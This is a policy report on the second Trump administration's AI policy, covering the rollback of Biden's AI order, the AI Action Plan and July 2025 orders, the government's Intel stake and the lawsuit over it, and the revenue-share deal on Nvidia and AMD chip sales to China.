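# The second Trump administration's mix of AI deregulation and state intervention

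## January to July 2025: fewer rules for AI, and the AI Action Plan

Since Donald Trump began his second term as US president on January 20, 2025, his administration has both deregulated artificial intelligence and intervened in the industry. It has repealed federal rules on AI developers and tried to discourage the states from writing their own. It has also offered the industry loans, federal land and help with foreign sales, set conditions on the models that agencies buy, and made the government a shareholder in a chipmaker. People who support deregulation because they think government should leave business alone usually dislike this kind of intervention.

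In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen argues that the government is coordinating the AI market by lowering the risk of building data centers, opening markets abroad and buying shares in suppliers. Chen says that describing these policies as deregulation, as is common, leaves out most of what the government is doing. Chen writes from the left and wants the state to use this power for workers rather than retreat. Free-market critics object to some of the same measures because they want the state to have less of this power.

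In this report, deregulation means repealing, weakening or declining to write rules that bind private companies. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through money, trade rules, land or purchasing. State capitalism is an economy of private firms in which the government owns shares in some of them or steers their decisions. Deregulation and industrial policy are compatible, since a faster permit and a cheap loan both make a data center easier to build. State capitalism is harder to reconcile with deregulation, because officials can still pressure a company informally after repealing a written rule.

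Four tools cover nearly everything the administration has done:

- removing a rule, so that a company no longer has to report, test or wait;
- lending or spending, which includes tax breaks and promises to buy;
- owning, where the government takes an equity stake (part-ownership of a company through its shares), as it did with Intel in August 2025;
- charging or directing, where officials ask a price for a permission or attach instructions to a contract, grant or licence.

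A single measure can use several of these at once. In the first half of 2025, nearly all the measures came in executive orders, which are the president's written instructions to federal agencies and cannot by themselves change a statute. A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a sentence, but spending is slower because only Congress can appropriate the money.

### What Trump repealed

President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. The actions covered eight policy areas, including biosecurity and civil rights. Most were tasks for the agencies themselves, such as writing reports, drafting guidelines and hiring.

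In Section 4.2, however, Biden put a duty on companies. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the Secretary of Commerce had to make developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could also be put to dangerous uses, report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behavior. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Harris and Jaikaran noted in 2024 that the threshold was higher than the amount of computing used to train most models then in use.

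The main federal rule on frontier models, those among the most capable when released, was a reporting requirement. Companies did not need permission to train or release any model. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

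Trump rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Three days later he issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required three White House advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Order 14110. Agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on federal AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

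The order deregulates AI, with one exception. In its opening lines, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which is a preference about how private products should behave. In July, this preference became a term of federal contracts.

### Stargate

The administration's first big AI event was the announcement of a data center project, which involved no change of rules. On January 21, 2025, his first full day in office, Trump announced the $500 billion project, called Stargate, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle (Fortune, 2025). Chen mistakenly dates the event to January 23. The joint press release, SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), and the news photograph of the four men in the White House's Roosevelt Room both carry a Washington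 dateline of January 21.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that "intends to invest" the $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, which was responsible for the financing, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Chen notes that none of the money was public. The White House hosted the announcement and the president endorsed the project, so Stargate used none of the four tools at its launch. It matters for policy because it showed, before any plan existed, what kind of construction the administration wanted.

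In late 2026, much of the Stargate project was still under construction. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* ranks the project's Abilene campus first among data centers being built in Texas. A second Texas campus, Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, was well into construction in October. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, still listed that site as under construction in September. The entry lists Oracle as the owner of the site's chips and OpenAI as their user, and projects computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company.

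None of these figures shows how much has been spent or how much capacity is operating, so they are not enough to determine whether the partners will reach $500 billion by January 2029. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a Data Center Knowledge article, reported in July that the project faced serious risks and that its organizers had yet to prove they could build infrastructure on that scale.

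The Frontier campus also shows how much the federal government does not control. The campus is to be powered by on-site gas engines, which needed a permit from Texas, and the state had stopped approving such plants for two months. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that the state granted a permit for 620 engines with 2,582 megawatts of capacity on November 19, 2026. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The incoming governor had campaigned on pausing all data center permits.

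### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, came out on July 23, 2025. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, its authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. They had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on. The White House counts about 90 recommended federal actions, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) counts over one hundred policy directives. All of them are recommendations, so an agency has to act before anything changes.

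Each of the plan's three "pillars" combines the removal of rules with state intervention, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The first pillar, on innovation, contains most of the deregulation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OMB was to work with every agency to revise or repeal such rules, along with guidance documents, memoranda and agreements between agencies. The AI Action Plan also recommended reviewing all investigations begun under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to make sure that none rests on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It called for the government to reopen settled cases and seek to modify or set aside orders and consent decrees on the same ground. Because the FTC applies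 general consumer law to AI companies one case at a time, dropping a case can loosen regulation of a company without the repeal of any rule.

Shortly before the AI Action Plan appeared, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and it required a statute. The AI Action Plan relies on federal funding instead. It recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funds consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with its powers. The plan says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it defines neither "prudent" nor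 "burdensome," its term for the state rules it opposes. In December 2025, Trump issued a separate order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

The same pillar contains a fair amount of industrial policy. The AI Action Plan recommended investing in manufacturing technology through federal programs including Title III of the Defense Production Act, which would provide money for industry. Biden had used the same Act to demand information from AI companies. The plan also recommended that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

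The AI Action Plan's second pillar, on infrastructure, calls for faster environmental permits, federal land for data centers, and a larger electric grid. CSET noted that the plan backs geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion but does not mention solar or wind. On semiconductors, the plan calls for the office that runs the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing and research, to remove "extraneous policy requirements" and deliver "a strong return on investment for the American taxpayer". It also promises to revive chipmaking without "saddling companies with sweeping ideological agendas", which CSET takes as a reference to Biden-era conditions such as childcare for workers. Removing requirements is ordinary deregulation, but the call for a return on investment deserves more notice than it got, because grants do not ordinarily pay the government a return, while shares in a company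 can.

The third pillar of the AI Action Plan, on diplomacy and security, called for selling more American AI to allies and less to rivals. It proposed new export controls on parts for chip-making machines, location checks on advanced chips, and secondary tariffs as one way to press allies that do not follow American controls. The plan also proposed a stricter rule on synthetic DNA than Biden's. Biden had told agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, but had suggested that a supplier's attestation could be enough. The plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Even in the deregulatory half of the program, officials were willing to add rules where they saw a threat to national security.

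### The three orders of July 23

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. Each has a section that reads like industrial policy or state direction, including the one whose title is about faster permitting.

In Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump promised "bold, large-scale industrial plans". A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, or if it protects national security. Any of four cabinet secretaries can also designate a project that meets none of these criteria. Qualifying projects get quicker reviews and a published timetable on a federal dashboard, and may be built on land belonging to the Interior, Energy and Defense departments. The Secretary of Commerce must also launch a financial support initiative, which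 could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a project's output for a set period, so that its lenders can count on the income.

One clause of Trump's order combines state support with deregulation by letting more projects take federal money without an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a review of "major federal actions", and federal money can turn a private project into one. Aid does not count as a major federal action if it gives the government no substantial control, and Trump ordered agencies to presume this is the case when the aid is below 50 percent of a project's total cost. A $1 billion data center could therefore take $400 million in federal loans, and the loans would not normally trigger a review.

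Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order of January 14, 2025, but kept its emphasis on quick permits and leases of federal land, as Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) points out. The administration has moved fastest on land. On July 24, one day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy announced four sites, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By about January 2026, Chen reports, the department was evaluating proposals from developers, but OSTP had given no further details of the financial support.

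Chen thinks the support is misconceived because data centers do not lack private capital. In Chen's view, public aid mainly makes the returns on that capital safer, while taxpayers carry risk without a share of the reward. Still, OpenAI asked the administration in a letter of October 27, 2025, to work with Congress on extending a CHIPS Act tax credit to AI data centers. Companies were already getting other help through the tax system. Chen cites an estimate that exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the Treasury $19 billion in 2025, and adds that Congress had restored the full immediate write-off of qualifying investments. These tax measures may well matter more than the Commerce initiative, and they did not require officials to choose projects.

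Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in the Federal Register (2025), is an example of directing. Trump wrote that government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but the order bars agencies from buying large language models, the kind behind chatbots, unless they meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires a model to be truthful, accurate about history and science, and open about uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As evidence of bias, Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

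The principles take effect through contracts. OMB had 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance, and new contracts after that must include the principles. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the system out of service. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or similar documents, OMB can make exceptions for national security systems, and no company has to sell to the government. Still, officials now have grounds to judge whether a private company's model is neutral, under a definition whose only example of bias comes from one side of American politics. A later president could keep the mechanism and change the example, or drop the order. A House Republican introduced a bill in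 August 2025 to write the order into law, but AIP's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025), the American Institute of Physics's page tracking the bill, lists no later step.

The administration moved into lending, and on paper into ownership, with Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* in the Federal Register (2025). Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a "full-stack" package for a country or region, with chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and state what federal help they want. The Commerce Secretary selects proposals in consultation with other departments. A group of agencies under the Secretary of State then supports the selected proposals with direct loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance, feasibility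 studies and equity investments.

Dean Ball, whom Chen calls the plan's primary author, said the program's purpose was to get AI data centers built in other countries. Ball defends the subsidies by arguing that companies can't enter some important countries without development finance, and that in others it speeds up construction. That argument is reasonable if the alternative is a Chinese system backed by Chinese finance. Chen worries that a government that takes the whole stack gives up some of its freedom to choose the parts and gives Washington a means of pressure. Around January 2026, the Commerce Department had not yet released the program's details, so there was little evidence for either view.

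### The free-market reception

CSET found early reaction to the plan largely positive, perhaps because so many of its recommendations had come from the companies and groups that sent comments. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, was also mostly positive. Its *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* (2025) welcomed the instruction to agencies to review and eliminate rules, which matched the foundation's own testimony, and the attempt to speed up permits, though it found the effect on construction unclear. It also welcomed the push to give federal employees AI tools. In a Pennsylvania pilot with 175 state employees, participants reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting and research.

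The foundation's doubts were about the discretion the plan gives federal agencies. The moratorium in Congress would have bound Republican and Democratic states alike. Under the plan, agencies whose leaders are close to the president decide which states have burdensome laws, which the foundation called a more politically directed tool. It gave the example of a $100 million National Science Foundation program of AI research grants to universities, some of which could be at risk because an official dislikes a state law that the university had no part in writing. It had the same concern about federal purchasing, where agencies would judge the political slant of software, and concluded that the plan "marks a departure from a purely free market approach".

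The point about the states can be answered. Several large companies had complained of a patchwork of state laws, and on a narrow reading agencies may withhold money only where a state's rules would make that particular grant less effective. But the wording also allows a wide reading, and the foundation was right that the result depends on how officials apply it. Surprisingly, its review did not object to the loans, grants and equity investments in the July orders, which were still only offers on paper.

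## August 2025 onward: the government's stake in Intel and the free-market objections

On August 22, 2025, a month after the July orders, the government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, paid for with grants that the Biden administration had already awarded the company.

### How the grants became shares

The CHIPS Act provided more than $52 billion in support, and Intel won more of it than any other company. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) gives the history of the awards. Richard Paisner is an Intel shareholder suing to undo the deal, so the complaint is one side's account, but much of it rests on contracts and public filings. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as the company reached milestones on factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel had also won about $3 billion for Secure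 Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies. That December, Intel's chief financial officer called the agreement "ironclad" when an interviewer asked whether the grants were at risk.

In March 2025, Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and set up an office in the Commerce Department to negotiate better deals. The administration put Intel's unpaid grants on hold that month, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). By late June, Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned.

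Lip-Bu Tan, who had invested in many Chinese companies as a venture capitalist, became Intel's chief executive in March 2025. On August 5, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Intel's chairman about those investments, some of them in firms with reported ties to the Chinese military. Two days later Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately", as S&P Global (2025) reported. Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary in the Oval Office on August 11.

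*Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Trump as telling Intel "I think you should pay us 10% of your company", after which "they said yes". He added that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job". But Trump told The Wall Street Journal that Tan answered only that he would consider it. The difference matters because Paisner argues that Trump and Tan settled the deal at that meeting and left the board nothing to decide. The board met on August 14, 20 and 22, and approved the deal at the third meeting.

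### The terms

Under the agreement Intel announced, the government buys 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion is CHIPS Act money that the Commerce Department had not yet paid, and $3.2 billion comes from the Secure Enclave program. The $11.1 billion figure, which both Trump and Intel have used, includes the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The 9.9 percent figure is based on the shares outstanding in June, before the deal. Counting the new shares, the stake is closer to 9 percent.

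The government paid about 17 percent less than Intel's closing share price of $24.80 on the day of the announcement. In *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*, Price and Liedtke (2025) put the immediate paper profit at $1.9 billion. That profit came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

The government gets no board seat and no right to inside information, and with limited exceptions it has to vote as the board recommends. It also holds a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. It can do so only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. At Intel's price in late November 2026, the government would make about $9 billion by exercising the warrant, again at the other shareholders' expense. Intel calls the government's ownership passive,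 but the warrant in effect penalizes selling the factories, one of the biggest decisions its board could face.

The Commerce Department also agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the 2024 grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allows, except for the Secure Enclave obligations. It dropped the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion.

### Why Trump says the shares were free

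Trump posted that the United States "paid nothing for these Shares", while Intel describes the same transaction as an $8.9 billion purchase. Trump considers the shares free because he treats the Biden awards as money the government had already spent. Intel counts the dollars it receives for the stock it issues.

Trump's account omits what the government gave up. As of late June, only $850 million of the unpaid CHIPS Act grants was for work that Intel had finished. Intel could have lost much of the rest by missing milestones, and Tan had announced in July that construction in Ohio would slow. The deal gave Intel the money sooner and with fewer conditions. That was worth something, though perhaps much less than a tenth of the company.

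Intel's shares have since risen sharply, closing at $57.40 on November 27, 2026, TechSpot reports, even after their worst day since 1974 in late October. At that price the government's stake is worth close to $25 billion, a paper gain of about $16 billion. One fund manager said in August 2025 that she could see no benefit to the taxpayer, but judged on price alone, she was wrong.

The gain does not show that the policy worked, because Congress did not fund chip grants to make money on stocks. The Biden administration wanted the United States to make 20 percent of the world's most advanced chips by 2030, up from zero, and a share price does not measure progress toward that goal. Intel's price could have risen for many reasons. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, put $5 billion into Intel within weeks of Tan's White House visit, according to Calcalist. Investors may also expect the government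 to steer business toward a company it partly owns, in which case some of the gain reflects the favoritism that critics fear. The price also does not show how Intel would have done if the Commerce Department had paid the grants without taking shares. Similarly, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the 2008 recession and lost roughly $10 billion on the shares, but that loss does not settle whether the rescue was a mistake.

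### Paisner's lawsuit

In March 2026, Paisner sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on Intel's behalf in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion" and asks the court to cancel the shares. Part of the case rests on consideration, the rule that each side of a contract must give something of value. If the government only promised to pay what it already owed, it gave nothing, and Paisner cites Trump's post, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL", as evidence. This argument is stronger for the $850 million than for the money that still depended on milestones.

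Paisner also accuses the directors of acting in their own interest, since the voting clause gives them control of the government's votes. According to the complaint, Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supports.

*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarizes internal Intel documents from the case, which the magazine WIRED reported on in November 2026. In August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary that the directors received, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's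 support could help Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers. According to the minutes of the board, the economic terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company". Two days later the directors approved a deal.

Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. This could be true even if Shapiro made a threat, since a company under pressure can still win concessions. The words "in their current form" also suggest that the directors hoped to change the offer. Comparing Shapiro's spoken offer with the signed contract would show how much the offer changed. Still, Shapiro's remarks are hard to read as an ordinary commercial proposal when his department was withholding money that Intel had earned.

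The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April 2026, and the department and Intel both filed motions to dismiss in May (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026.

### Whether the CHIPS Act allows equity

Paisner's second argument does not depend on threats. The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, and Paisner says that neither it nor any other law lets the Commerce Department own part of a listed company. If that is right, the deal is void even if Intel's directors agreed to it freely. The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce, argues that the Act expressly allows the arrangement.

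Tierney (2025) explains in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that the Commerce Department believes its discretion over paying grants includes the power to ask for shares as a condition. Tierney, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, considers this a leap from spending to investing and thinks the deal probably broke the law. In 2008, by contrast, Congress explicitly authorized the financial rescue program under which the government took stakes. While Congress was considering the CHIPS Act, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to require equity in return for aid, but it failed. The amendment's failure supports Paisner's position only slightly, because Congress declined to require equity but did not forbid it.

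A former Pentagon official makes a better argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. Congress has given a handful of agencies the power to take equity, among them the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. It would have had little need to do so if every agency that makes grants already had this power. In 2026, Congress was also considering a change to the Defense Production Act that would formally let the president take stakes in companies.

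The government's case has some legal support. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had attached a profit-sharing condition to Intel's grants, and a court might see shares as a similar condition. Tierney also cites Peter Harrell's view that the government has "colorable legal authority", meaning a plausible legal basis, to take stakes far more often than it has. Still, Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

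### The free-market case

Free-market critics would oppose the deal even if the law clearly allowed it. They mainly worry that Intel and its customers will make decisions to please the president. *Republicans discover socialism isn't so bad when they do it* (Condon, 2025) reports two examples from Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Intel might go ahead with its Ohio factory even if that is impractical, and other companies might buy inferior Intel chips because they need "the political win". Shapiro's remark about customers makes the second example more plausible than it looked at the time. *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that Lincicome called the episode "straight-up coercion" after the documents came out.

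The administration answers that its stake is passive and that Intel matters unusually to national security. The claim of passivity is weak, because Trump used a social media post to force Tan to come to Washington, and his officials used unpaid grants as leverage, before the government owned any shares. The government keeps those tools even without a board seat. It would also keep them under a ban on federal shareholding, which limits the critics' case against ownership. But ownership adds a motive to use them. James Secreto, who worked on the CHIPS Act grants under Biden, said that the administration "now owns Intel's success or failure" and asked how far it would go to defend its investment.

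Federal ownership can also come with formal control. In June 2025, the government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel on the condition that it receive a "golden share", a special share with veto rights, in U.S. Steel. *The Push Toward State-directed Capitalism Undermines Market Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a free-market policy group, notes that U.S. Steel planned to stop production at a mill in Granite City, Illinois, but would need the government's approval to idle it further, close it or sell it. The forum expects capital like this mill to sit idle.

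The American Action Forum also objects to the government favoring particular firms. Once the government owns part of a company, it has an interest in that company's survival, and it can award the company contracts or write rules that suit it. Competitors then have reason to spend money on lobbying instead of better products. Some of Trump's officials have made similar arguments. Gail Slater, as head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that national champions "are too often national chokepoints". The forum exaggerates, at least about Intel, when it says that the government has "effectively nationalized" the companies involved, because private investors still own about nine-tenths of Intel's shares.

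The administration has a stronger reply on supply chains. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge logic chips in the United States, so the government had no domestic rival to treat unfairly in that part of the market. The former Pentagon official criticizes how the administration makes its deals but agrees that markets alone can leave dangerous gaps. The United States was the main producer of rare earth magnets in the 1990s and now depends on China for them. Biden had also favored Intel, giving it the largest CHIPS Act award, so critics who object to picking winners have reason to object to the grants too.

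Losing foreign sales is a more specific risk. The forum argues that foreign buyers may avoid a company whose profits partly go to the US government, and Intel gave its investors a similar warning. The rise in Intel's share price is weak evidence about whether buyers have done so.

Other objections concern precedent. Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky asked whether the purchase was "a step toward socialism", and fellow Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said he could not see how it fit with free-market capitalism. An unnamed White House official told Condon that the Intel and U.S. Steel deals, along with an agreement to take a cut of Nvidia's China sales, were one-offs. But the critics were right about precedent, as Trump publicly promised to make such deals "all day long" and his economic adviser Kevin Hassett also predicted more.

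Lincicome also argued that the government had better ways to help Intel, including subsidies, long-term contracts, visas, and relief from tariffs, permitting rules and taxes. The administration defends the stake as fair to taxpayers. "We should get an equity stake for our money", Lutnick said. Subsidies and tax relief do cost the public money and usually bring no direct return. But Intel's original grant included profit-sharing, so taxpayers already had a claim on some of the upside without owning shares. The administration gave up that claim, at least on the first $2.2 billion, to get shares. The shares have been lucrative so far, but they carry a risk of loss that the profit-sharing did not.

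### The view from the left

Sanders supported the deal. He has long argued that companies should not receive billions in public money "without getting anything in return". Other writers on the left accept public ownership but dislike this form. Tierney complains that taxpayers bear a shareholder's risk while the government has promised to vote with management and has dropped the conditions that made the grants serve a public purpose. Norway and Singapore also own shares through state funds, but under legislation and with public oversight. Tierney calls the American version "lawless state capitalism", a phrase from the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Huyue Zhang.

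Tierney thinks the government has too little control over Intel and Lincicome thinks it has too much, but they are talking about different kinds of control. The government gave up most of its formal rights in the contract and kept its informal power over grants, permits and the president's public statements. The former Pentagon official wants Congress to pass a law that defines when the government may take equity, prohibits conflicts of interest and prevents political patronage. Such a law would meet many of Tierney's objections but would not satisfy Lincicome, who thinks the government should not own the shares at all.

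### More stakes

The administration has kept investing in companies without such a law. By late November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' Government Deal Tracker listed 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025 (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). A White House spokesman said the investments focus on "securing and reshoring America's critical supply chains". Many are in mining and critical minerals rather than AI. The Defense Department bought $400 million of stock and warrants in the rare earths company MP Materials a month before the Intel deal. In 2026, it set up a unit to arrange deals of up to $200 billion.

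The Commerce Department now asks chip companies for equity from the start instead of converting old grants. On July 29, 2026, it announced letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million in research funding, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The companies work on technologies such as memory, advanced packaging and photonics, which uses light to carry data. Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026) lists an equity stake as a condition of every award. The stakes would be small and non-controlling. The companies must still pass a review before they sign final agreements, so the sums may shrink.

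Unlike Intel, these companies know the terms before they apply, but they may not have much choice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at the separate CHIPS Act program for factories and equipment. Its report, *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), found that the Commerce Department had begun to consider whether a company would provide equity when deciding how much money to award.

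## August 2025 onward: payments on chip sales to China and pressure on Nvidia

On August 11, 2025, eleven days before the Intel agreement, Trump confirmed a revenue-share deal in which Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for permission to sell them there. The Financial Times, which broke the story, said no company had ever made such a deal, according to Axios' *Trump's command capitalism playbook signals a new economic era*.

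### How export licences work

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which products need one, for which countries and for which buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that BIS assesses AI chips by total processing performance and by performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. A company must apply for a licence to sell China a chip above the limits, and BIS may start from a presumption of denial or approval, or judge each case separately. The rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so Nvidia needs a licence even though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its chips.

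Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the export limits. After BIS restricted its A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted those chips in 2023, and Nvidia released the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

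On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing national security. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July, the administration said it would allow the sales. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. Since the chip had not changed, the reversal looks like a trade concession rather than a new judgment about risk.

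### The 15 percent deal

The licences had still not arrived in early August. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on the 15 percent payment on August 6, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) quotes Trump as saying he first wanted 20 percent and calling Nvidia's H20 chip "obsolete". AMD's deal covered a similar chip, the MI308.

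Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent under the deal but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned that a request for the money could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors with no such arrangement. By then it had shipped no H20s under the new licences, according to the filing quoted by Capital Brief.

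Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licences. A 15 percent share of that would be $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia paid it. One Wall Street research firm had estimated that the arrangement would raise about $2 billion, which would have required more than $13 billion in sales.

### The legal objections

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". Calling the charge something else does not necessarily avoid the ban. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved it.

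Dong (2026) explains in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts tell a fee from a tax by asking whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it matches the cost of a government service. A 15 percent share of revenue rises with the value of the sales and is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence. Dong, a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group on technology safety, adds that only Congress can raise general revenue, so the president would need its authorization for such a charge in any case.

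The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a more direct obstacle, because it provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering an application for an export licence. In September 2025, House Democrats Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025) cited this ban when they asked the administration to reverse the deal. They also cited *United States v. IBM*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision against a tax on insurance for exports.

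Trump defended the payment by saying that he was giving Nvidia a release and wanted it to pay the country something in return. The Tax Policy Center suspects that the parties wanted the payments to look voluntary, which would be a poor defense if Nvidia could not get a licence without paying. The government has a better answer to the constitutional objection, because the H20 ships from Taiwan and so arguably is not exported "from any State". Dong concedes that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. But that answer does not help with the fee ban, which applies wherever the chip ships from. Trump's own account supports a challenge under the ban because it ties the payment directly to the licence.

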